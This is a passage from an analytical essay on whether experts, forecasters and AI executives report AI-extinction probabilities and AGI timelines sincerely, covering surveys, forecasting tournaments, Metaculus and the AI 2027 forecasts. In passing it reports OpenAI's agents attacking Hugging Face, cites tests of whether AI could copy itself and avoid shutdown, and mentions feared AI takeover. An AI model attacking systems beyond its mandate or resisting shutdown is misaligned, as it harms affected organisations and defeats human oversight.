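Other groups could bias the result in either direction. Researchers who dislike the survey may refuse to answer it, as Dietterich did. Of 12 people who told AI Impacts in 2024 why they had declined, two objected to what such research might lead to. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or similar outcomes than others did. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects such surveys attract junior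 people and people who are keen to be heard.

Selection bias is stronger when people have to give their names. Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI risk, recorded interviews with current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits the group is not representative. It found people through its own contacts, and those who agreed were mainly people with something to say. Even if they were all sincere, their average view would be a poor guide to what their colleagues think.

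Selection also happens before any survey, when people choose careers. People who expect AI to progress quickly are more likely to work on it, so AI researchers may expect human-level AI too soon even if they answer honestly. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* found that, in an older collection of predictions, people working specifically on AGI expected it about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. The AGI researchers may simply know more, so selection probably explains at most those two decades. Selection and knowledge could also both contribute to the gap in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The effect of selection on risk estimates is harder to guess, because people who expect a catastrophe might avoid the field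 or might enter it to prevent one.

### The public and political parties

In an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News, 53% of 1,770 American adults said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). This figure can't be compared with the researchers' medians because "somewhat likely" could mean 5% to one person and 60% to another.

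The 53% figure also can't show whether beliefs about AI risk follow party. Neither party has the loyalty of half the population, so a belief held by 53% of adults can't be confined to one party, but it could be much more common in one than in the other. To find out, pollsters would have to compare Democrats' and Republicans' answers to the same question. A large gap caused by expressive answers would be surprising, because party loyalty can only change people's answers if they know which answer suits their party. On AI they have had mixed signals, since President Trump and members of Congress from both parties reacted very differently to Jacob Coxon's warning.

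### The missing experiment

None of the surveys described here offered a randomly chosen group of respondents a reward for accuracy. AI Impacts' $50 payment does not depend on what people answer. There is therefore no direct evidence of how many AI researchers give expressive answers, and the signs in the existing data can only make expressive answering seem more or less likely.

Part of the AI Impacts survey would suit such an experiment. In 2023, researchers estimated when AI would be able to do particular tasks, such as building a payment-processing site, and gave several at least a 50% chance by 2028. AI Impacts could pay a random half of its respondents for accuracy on questions like these and see whether payment makes the answers of people who want AI to speed up more similar to those of people who want it to slow down. If payment made no difference, the extinction answers could still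 be expressive. The pandemic predictions that Allcott and colleagues paid for suggest that expressive answering can vary by topic even within one survey.

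## AI questions on forecasting platforms and in tournaments

Forecasting tournaments and platforms reward accuracy, which none of the AI surveys did. The reward should discourage insincere answers, but how strongly it does so depends on what the organizers reward. For the long-range questions that matter most in the AI debate, the reward is often indirect or a long way off.

### The 2022 tournament

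Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how it worked. Participants first forecast alone, then debated online in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later the organizers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again and revised their forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on 59 questions.

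For forecasts about years after 2030, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which scored participants on how well they predicted the other experts' and superforecasters' answers rather than on their own forecasts. Someone who believed that AI had a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 could therefore state 20% without hurting his score, provided he still correctly predicted what everyone else would state. Teammates might challenge his 20%, but he would have almost as little money at stake as someone answering a survey. The organizers also awarded prizes for persuasive written arguments.

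The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. "Catastrophe" means the death of more than a tenth of humanity, and "extinction" includes the population falling below 5,000. The experts in the last two rows specialize in the risk being forecast.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
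| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI in percentage points. The ratios for AI and nuclear war are similar, however. AI experts' figure for extinction from AI is about eight times the superforecasters', and nuclear experts' figure for extinction from nuclear war is about seven times. Loyalty to the AI-safety camp can't explain the nuclear gap, but a more general cause would explain both. People who think a danger is serious may be more likely to make a career of studying it, or superforecasters may be more comfortable with numbers far below 1%. Temperament would also help explain why individuals who gave high numbers for AI tended to give high numbers for other dangers.

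Some participants may have given lower probabilities than they believed. The organizers' background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. One participant, who put AI extinction at 22%, suspected that many others saw the best-known estimate, about 10%, as the "doomer" position and did not want to sound crazier than that. This is one person's guess about other people's motives. If it is right, conformity lowered some forecasts, and a reader who assumes that worried people always exaggerate would adjust those forecasts in the wrong direction.

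The strongest sign of bias comes from comparing near and distant questions. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is less likely to embarrass them. Deliberate exaggeration would produce the same pattern, since it is safest when nobody can check the forecast. So would an honest belief that AI becomes dangerous only above some level of ability that it had not reached in 2022.

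The same proponents also overestimated how high other people's long-range AI forecasts would be. These predictions were rewarded for accuracy and could be checked by the end of the tournament, so even someone knowingly inflating his own forecast had every reason to predict other people's carefully. The error therefore looks more like congenial inference than misreporting. These participants seem to have thought their own view was more widely shared than it was.

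Differences over timelines explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organizers asked some participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters' and was still six times as high under the shared assumption. These ratios are rough, because only 23 experts answered and the follow-up defined extinction less precisely, but they suggest that most of the disagreement is about what AGI would do.

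The superforecasters' low forecasts don't seem to express contempt for the subject either. When the organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among efforts to reduce the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share of each.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Few participants changed their forecasts much, even though they could earn money by persuading others. One, commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, partly blamed "strong team identities fomenting tribal stubbornness". Others described a format that made persuasion difficult. They argued in written comment threads with people they knew only by username, and some waited more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details. A superforecaster complained that the organizers had spread the debate too thinly across the 59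 questions, when a few central disagreements about AI needed most of the time. Some answers were also careless, and one forecaster estimated that fewer than 100 people will ever live in the future.

A failure to converge under these conditions is weak evidence of allegiance. The evidence would be stronger if people had discussed the same few points at length and still disagreed. FRI tried this kind of longer, focused discussion next.

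Self-selection is harder to dismiss. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% against 19%. A commenter argued that spending evenings on forecasting tournaments fits how superforecasters already see themselves, but is an odd thing for an academic to do. The experts who stayed may therefore be unusually open to odd ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone.

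Excluding the experts with links to effective altruism could lower the median a lot. In the extreme case where all of them gave higher numbers than every other expert, the median of the remaining 58% would be the 29th percentile of the whole group. A similar calculation for the AI Impacts survey removed only a tenth of respondents and left the median unchanged, whereas this one would remove 42%. But going to a meetup is a weak measure of allegiance, and people may go because they already worry about extinction.

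The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

### Sceptics and worriers in the same room

In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 22 people it picked because they disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, recommended by the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Because the size of the gap between the groups' views reflects how FRI recruited them, the change in that gap over eight weeks of reading, written discussion and video calls is more informative.

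In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments contributed little to this modest drop. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the stalemate.

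The two groups agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, which the concerned group expected by 2045 and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery.

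A sceptic who wanted to make fears about AI look silly would hardly say 30%. The sceptics probably meant what they said and expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group started from a different precedent, the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. But a suspicious reader could still see signalling in the forecasts, because the groups disagreed most about the chance of doom by 2100. People use that number in public debate to show which side they are on, while hardly anyone argues in public about the year 3000.

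FRI also asked participants to look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. FRI calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. People who can say which test result would change their number, and by how much, probably have some model behind it. But by the participants' own estimates, almost all of their disagreement would remain in 2030.

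Both groups also said they would learn a lot from knowing whether their own peers had changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is mostly because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new evidence, but it could not distinguish this explanation from a wish to agree with peers.

The two groups may also have differed in temperament. The sceptics put in a median of 80 hours against the concerned group's 31, met more deadlines and answered more emails, which may mean they were more conscientious. Early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience. But nobody had given the participants a personality test, and the nine superforecasters among the sceptics had already shown that they enjoy this kind of work.

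### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament and its follow-up were single events, but since June 2025 FRI has surveyed a standing panel of computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, and compared them with members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between people and about half to the uncertainty each person expresses about their own answer. That does not look like two camps repeating fixed figures, though the average includes many questions that have little to do with the camps.

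The panel answers some questions more than once, so its forecasts can show whether members change their minds. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, members estimated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved in nine months. In 2022 the two groups had argued for four months and barely changed their views. Watching AI systems improve may change minds more than debate does, although this question was about AI's importance rather than its danger, and importance is probably easier to concede.

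The two groups hardly differ on timelines. FRI asked for the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80% in both groups. If it happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. Combining the experts' two answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Under FRI's demanding definition, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

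Letting the panel vote on whether AGI has arrived avoids a dispute about who decides, but panellists are then forecasting the vote rather than AGI's arrival. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 and thinks most of the panel will be slow to admit it should give a later date. FRI itself confused the two kinds of forecast. It asked panellists what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030, and first published the average answer, 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid progress", would have appeared to give it a 25% chance. Readers objected, and FRI corrected its report and its post *Introducing LEAP*.

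The panel's catastrophe forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI is assumed to progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. The median expert also attributes about 30% of all risk of such a catastrophe to AI in the slow case and 67% in the rapid one. A campaigner could truthfully quote either 2% or 10% as the view of AI experts, so the quoted figure can vary fivefold even if every respondent answered honestly.

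Superforecasters do not always give lower estimates of AI risk than other groups. They gave a median probability of 70% that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Their lower estimates on other questions therefore seem to reflect doubt that AI could kill billions of people, rather than general optimism. In 2022, many teams argued that hunting down isolated island and jungle populations would be extremely difficult and that an AI would have little reason to try.

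### Metaculus and the date of AGI

Anybody can forecast on Metaculus, and about 1,800 people have done so on its question about when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear. The question was already open in early 2020 and had not resolved by October 2026, so forecasts on it had not yet affected anyone's score. The published median has still attracted headlines, such as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Someone who wanted to influence the debate would therefore have an audience long before a bad forecast lowered their score.

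The median for weakly general AI has moved a long way. In early 2020 it was around 2050, and by the time of The Decoder's article it had come forward to January 2026. More recently it moved as follows:

| Date of the forecast | Median date for weakly general AI | Distance ahead |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 24 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 months |
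| October 2026 | September 2027 | 11 months |

Part of the delay in the crowd's date between August 2025 and July 2026 reflects only the passage of time. If a forecaster thinks AI of this kind is equally likely to arrive in any given month, provided it has not arrived already, each month without it pushes their median back by a month. That would account for 11 of the 16 months by which the crowd's date moved back, so the crowd had become only slightly more sceptical. Over the next three months, the date moved almost a year earlier.

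A crowd trying to make AGI look either imminent or distant should not have let the date slip for a year and then brought it forward again. The two questions also moved in opposite directions between June and July 2026, when the date for weakly general AI slipped by two months and the date for general AI came forward by about four, from February 2033 to October 2032. By October 2026, the date for general AI was November 2030. Forecasters responding separately to news about each question would produce this mixture.

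New forecasters can also move the predicted date. In 2022, about 60 people joined one of the AGI questions within a few days, perhaps because of excitement about new AI papers. This raised the number of forecasters by a fifth, and the predicted date moved earlier. New forecasters do not explain much of the change in 2026, when the number on the weakly general question rose only from about 1,700 in June to about 1,800 in October. However, Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so a small active group has more influence than its share of forecasters.

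Some forecasts also look neglected. In October 2026, the crowd still put a quarter of its probability on weakly general AI having arrived before 23 September 2026. Some of these forecasters may think an existing system qualifies, and others may not have looked at the question for months.

The swings in the Metaculus median show that forecasters aren't steadily pushing the date in one direction, but they could still have a constant bias. If they always placed AGI five years too early, the median would rise and fall with the news in the same way. People who choose to forecast AGI probably take it more seriously than most. On the other hand, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all had shortened their estimates in recent years. Posturing is unlikely to explain a shift shared by groups with such different motives, though 80,000 Hours considered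 none of the five especially reliable.

Metaculus forecasts of human extinction are lower than an alarmist crowd would give. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the Metaculus estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points. In October, 168 forecasters gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. But these figures may be lower than what the forecasters believe, because forecasters can collect a score only if humanity survives, which rewards low estimates.

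A prediction market gives people a reason to be accurate before a question resolves. A trader who thinks the crowd's date is too late can buy shares in an earlier one and sell them at a profit if other traders come to agree. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*, a very small play-money market, stood at 76%, meaning that its traders expected the first system to satisfy Metaculus to fall short of what the market's creator would call AGI. The creator alone will decide the outcome, and only after the Metaculus question resolves, so the few traders are partly betting on one person's judgment. If they are right, some of the 20-year gap between Metaculus's forecast of November 2030 and the expert panel's of 2050 comes from different definitions of AGI.

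## Individual probabilities quoted in public debate

A forecaster on Metaculus who overstates a probability barely moves the published median, but a newspaper that quotes one named person gives readers that person's number alone. Named people also have employers, causes and reputations, and in 2025 and 2026 their opponents often accused them of choosing their forecasts for effect.

### Is p(doom) a badge?

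According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, p(doom) began as an inside joke, and some people now adopt the term to signal that they belong to the in-group. The evidence that they also adjust the number to fit in is mostly anecdotal. One critic, for example, cites a half-remembered social media joke about effective altruists shunning people whose p(doom) is too low.

The suspicion that p(doom) figures serve advocacy is about as old as the term. In a 2010 online comment, the programmer who seems to have coined it warned readers against getting their p(doom) from an organization that wanted their money to save the world.

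The Cosmos Institute mainly objects that nobody faces consequences for a wrong p(doom). Someone who says 30% can point to the other 70% if AI turns out well. In 1662 the merchant John Graunt worked out from parish records that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before the age of six, and anyone could have caught a mistake by checking the same records. Nobody can check the investor Marc Andreessen's 0% or Eliezer Yudkowsky's 95% or more in this way. The institute's essay recommends stating claims that experiments could refute, such as whether a particular training method makes an AI deceptive.

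Defenders of the question reply that even a rough figure explains why people disagree about policy. One of them hosts an interview show about AI risk and asks his guests for a number. More than a third either give one outside the range of 10% to 90% or dispute the idea of giving one. If everyone's answer fell within that range, he would agree that arguing over 30% or 70% was a waste of time. He cites a debate between the policy analyst Dean Ball and Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI. Their positions became much clearer to him when Ball said under 0.1% and Tegmark said over 90%.

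Both sides could be right. If people picked a number to match their camp, it would fit the policies they support at least as closely as if they had worked out the risk first. The Tegmark and Ball example therefore shows that asking for a probability is a quick way to learn someone's position, but not that the probability led them to it. It is more informative to ask what evidence would lower the number and which policy the person would then drop.

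### Accusations of exaggeration

On 12 September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He proposed outside evaluators inside every leading AI company, common rules for companies in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Anthropic was about to go public. Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that "existential risk" was the company's marketing department. In October, Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of the listing (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*).

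David Sacks had been making the accusation for longer. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article, quotes him as saying in May 2025 that Amodei made headlines with "the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern". In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage.

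These critics suggest two motives. One is money, on the theory that a product dangerous enough to end the world must also be worth buying. The evidence for this is weak. After Amodei's essay, people speculated that the banks handling the listing would lower the price or postpone it, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* Anthropic went ahead in November at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion (Wilcox, 2026, *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*). Nobody knows what the company would have been worth without the warnings, but investors evidently did not see them as purely good news.

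The critics have a better case on the other motive, which is winning favourable rules. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. If a rule costs rivals more than it costs Anthropic, the company benefits whether the danger is large or small. Karpf still thinks Amodei believes what he says, but argues that the concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing.

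The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that METR, the evaluator Amodei named, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. These ties are a good reason to want other evaluators as well, but they aren't evidence of whether Amodei overstates the risk.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives the fullest reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), arguing that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, and that the executives were worried before they had companies to promote. In October 2013, Amodei, who did not then work in technology, took part in a long debate with Yudkowsky about AI safety strategy. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped they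 could be made to cooperate. His 2026 proposals are recognizably the same idea.

This record makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears for the stock-market listing. But Alexander's excerpts from those years contain no probability to compare with a later one, so the record can't show whether he exaggerates his fears now. Alexander's claim that outsiders are just as worried rests partly on the AI Impacts survey. That survey is good evidence that many outsiders worry, but it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, which makes it poor evidence about whether insiders worry more.

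Campaigners face the same charge without the commercial part. Wilcox accuses a network of funders and advocacy groups of amplifying fear to win regulation, and writes that a communications firm sought interviews for Coxon after he resigned. Coxon evidently wanted an audience, but someone who sincerely expected a catastrophe would want one too.

The campaigners and the company are also divided. *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, in the hostile newsletter Dossier, reports that Tegmark, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Nate Soares of MIRI signed a "MisAnthropic Statement" in November. It accuses Anthropic of exploiting its reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions. Some of the people most worried about AI therefore share the sceptics' suspicion of Anthropic's motives, though they disagree with them completely about the danger.

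### Short timelines from company leaders

Critics, including the scientists who wrote to Ursula von der Leyen, also suspect executives of giving too early a date for human-level AI in order to attract investment. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, that forecast is unlikely to come true, and the company deserves some credit for making a prediction at all but should have defined it more precisely and added intermediate predictions that people could check.

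A near deadline normally suggests that a forecaster is serious, because people will soon find out if the forecast was wrong. But this deadline falls a few months after Anthropic sold its shares, so an executive who wanted only to impress investors could have chosen the same date and lost little by missing it.

Amodei also warned in his September essay, according to Trent, that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet and do "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". The word "could" makes this forecast nearly impossible to score. If no such takeover has happened by September 2027, Amodei can say that it was only a possibility, or that his warning helped to prevent it.

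### Accusations of playing risk down

Most large technology companies would lose more from regulation than they would gain from public alarm about AI. There is some direct evidence that this has influenced what executives wanted people to say. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. Zuckerberg may also have thought that Musk was wrong, since in 2016 he called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid.

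Sam Altman's statements changed as OpenAI grew. In February 2015, before he co-founded the company, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023, when he ran one of the most valuable start-ups in the world, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, he backed Amodei's call to slow down and told an interviewer that safety concerns made it an "ill-advised moment to go public". Each change could have been a sincere response to new evidence or a response to his changing business interests. The last one may have required little sacrifice, since OpenAI had already indicated it was unlikely to list before 2027.

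Investors and their allies rarely give a number when they play down risk, which makes their claims harder to check than the campaigners'. Andreessen does give one, 0%, but it is more a rejection of the question than an estimate. In August 2026 Sacks said that testing models before release would mean "China's gonna win", a forecast with no probability, date or definition of winning. Sacks, a technology investor, also has an interest in the outcome. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because they serve his company has the same reason to discount predictions of disaster from people who would profit if there were no rules.

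### Tact

People with the most alarming beliefs have a reason to hide them, because an extreme number makes them easy to dismiss. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned of massive risks but criticized "doomerism" and people who think about AI risk in "a quasi-religious way". A critic who shares many of his worries objected that it is reasonable to think an AI takeover very likely. When an executive known for his warnings uses such language, a researcher who puts the probability of takeover at 70% has a good reason to say "a serious risk" instead.

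Many safety researchers talk cheerfully about their work without mentioning that they expect it to fail. If asked how high the risk is, they may say "high", but a climate scientist would say the same about climate change. A probability such as 70% is more informative. The p(doom) question may encourage some people to exaggerate while getting others to admit how worried they are.

Some advocates recommend leaving numbers out of public arguments. One advises saying that "we're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology", because explicit probabilities sound strange to most people and an unfamiliar claim is already hard enough to accept. He wants to be more persuasive without hiding anything, but his audience still can't tell whether he believes 5% or 95%.

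Safety advocates disagree about whether such tact amounts to lying. For someone judging a stated probability, it matters most whether the speaker would answer a direct question honestly. Suppose that Ruth, the researcher in the earlier examples, believes the probability is 60% and testifies in favour of a law on safety reports. If she talks only about cyberattacks, a legislator will underestimate her alarm, but he can correct this by asking her. If he asks and she says 30%, he cannot find out her real view. Her silence therefore damages a record of stated probabilities much less than a false figure would, even if both leave the legislator equally misinformed at first.

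### Checking a number against its author's record

A reader can check whether a person who publishes a probability defines the event, gives different audiences the same figure, revises it both up and down, and gives reasons for it. *AI 2027* is a good test case because its contributors have published so many forecasts.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now define their forecasts precisely. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their earlier forecasts were less clear. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledged confusion over whether the team's dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. The supplementary materials implied that they did, but some team members had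 assumed that they didn't. Since August, all the forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically possible, so quoting them as plain predictions makes the team sound more certain of an early date than it is.

The authors have been less careful on social media. In November 2026 Eli Lifland posted that he feared people could lose control of the future within three to twelve months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes an OpenAI employee's complaint that some people use such phrases to mean total extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. The post may express the same belief as the paper, but unlike the paper, it is too vague for a reader to test.

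Geoffrey Hinton's figures are harder to reconcile. Politicians usually quote 10% to 20%, while Alexander quotes him as saying in 2023 that the chance was "between 10% and 50%". Hinton may have changed his mind, or a listener may have recorded only part of his answer. Such differences are weak evidence that a speaker adjusts estimates to suit the audience unless they follow a pattern, such as a higher number for campaigners and a lower one for investors.

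The table shows how Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo have revised their median dates for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most of the dates come from Lifland's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The April 2026 dates are approximate and are based on AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which reports that the medians became earlier by about a year and a half.

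| When stated | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo moved his forecast date later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, while he was becoming famous for the scenario *AI 2027* and White House advisers were using signs of slow progress against him. These revisions are the best evidence in the record that he was reporting his beliefs, since a campaigner who cared only about urgency would have kept quiet about them.

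The title is a weaker point, because few readers would distinguish the most likely year from the median. Lifland says in AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview, that the scenario roughly followed Kokotajlo's median date when the team began writing. By publication, it was about a year earlier than Kokotajlo's median and about four years earlier than Lifland's. The team replies that 2027 was their single most likely year and that they never claimed to be confident in it. The most likely year can be earlier than the median. If someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median falls in 2030.

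In January 2026 the Irish Examiner ran the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, and gave 2034 as the team's new date for superintelligence. Lifland complains that several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. They also took dates based on Lifland's assumptions from the project's website and attributed them to Kokotajlo.

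Lifland also revised his date five times between 2021 and April 2025, moving it earlier each time, a pattern that honest forecasters should avoid. If revisions were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction about one time in 16. This suggests that he was slow to accept evidence of fast progress, which is a forecasting error but hardly advocacy. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the forecasters who shortened their timelines in November 2026 should have made many of these changes months earlier.

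The forecasters publish their reasons, including unflattering ones, and few forecasters in any field disclose so much. Lifland writes that he moved his date from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he had spent time around people with shorter timelines. He may have been learning from colleagues or conforming to them, and he does not claim to know which. In a footnote to the August 2026 update, the forecasters concede that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose their model's inputs. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had already seen the output of a simpler version. Congenial inference would work this way if it occurred.

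In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario's predictions and estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted speed. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

### The November 2026 revision

On 10 November 2026 the team announced that all its members now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the author with the shortest timelines, had given a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. The November announcement also called for an industry-wide pause, a policy that the forecast supports.

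The main reason for the change was a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November, a big enough surprise that an honest forecaster should make a big change.

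However, readers can't check the evidence behind it. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data in the METR report, saying they could help competitors. OpenAI published richer data about its own research and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than *AI 2027* projects, and that the gap is growing. Mowshowitz, who thinks the *AI 2027* forecasters moved in the right direction, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

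Naam also calls the forecasters honest, and his criticism doesn't depend on their being dishonest. If 2027 passes without such a system, people will be tempted to conclude that the forecasters were posturing, but it will show only that they were wrong. If the system does arrive, that won't prove they were sincere, since someone who exaggerates can be right by luck.

The checks can also mislead because a sincere forecaster can fail them. Yudkowsky's figure has stayed close to certainty, which could mean that he is advertising a position or that he has thought about the problem for decades and found no reason to change his mind. Most experts have never written down a definition or a list of past estimates because nobody asked them to. A well-advised company, meanwhile, could pass the checks without believing its own number, by defining its terms, keeping its story consistent, publishing plausible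 reasons and occasionally making a small revision in the unwelcome direction. Passing takes care and time but doesn't require risking money on the forecast.

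## Betting on AI catastrophe as a test of sincerity

A person who bets on a forecast that he doesn't believe can expect to lose money. The economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have repeatedly challenged people who predict an AI catastrophe to bet on it, and critics complain that they treat reluctance to bet as a reason to dismiss the prediction. Applied to Ruth, the imaginary researcher of the earlier examples, the argument has four premises:

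1. Ruth believes AI has a high chance of killing everyone by a certain date.
2. Someone offers her a bet on that date that is profitable if her belief is right.
3. She can make use of the winnings and has no cheaper way of getting the same money.
4. Nothing else about the bet puts her off, such as looking ridiculous.

If all four are true, Ruth should accept. If she refuses, at least one is false, and people who call her insincere are assuming it is the first.

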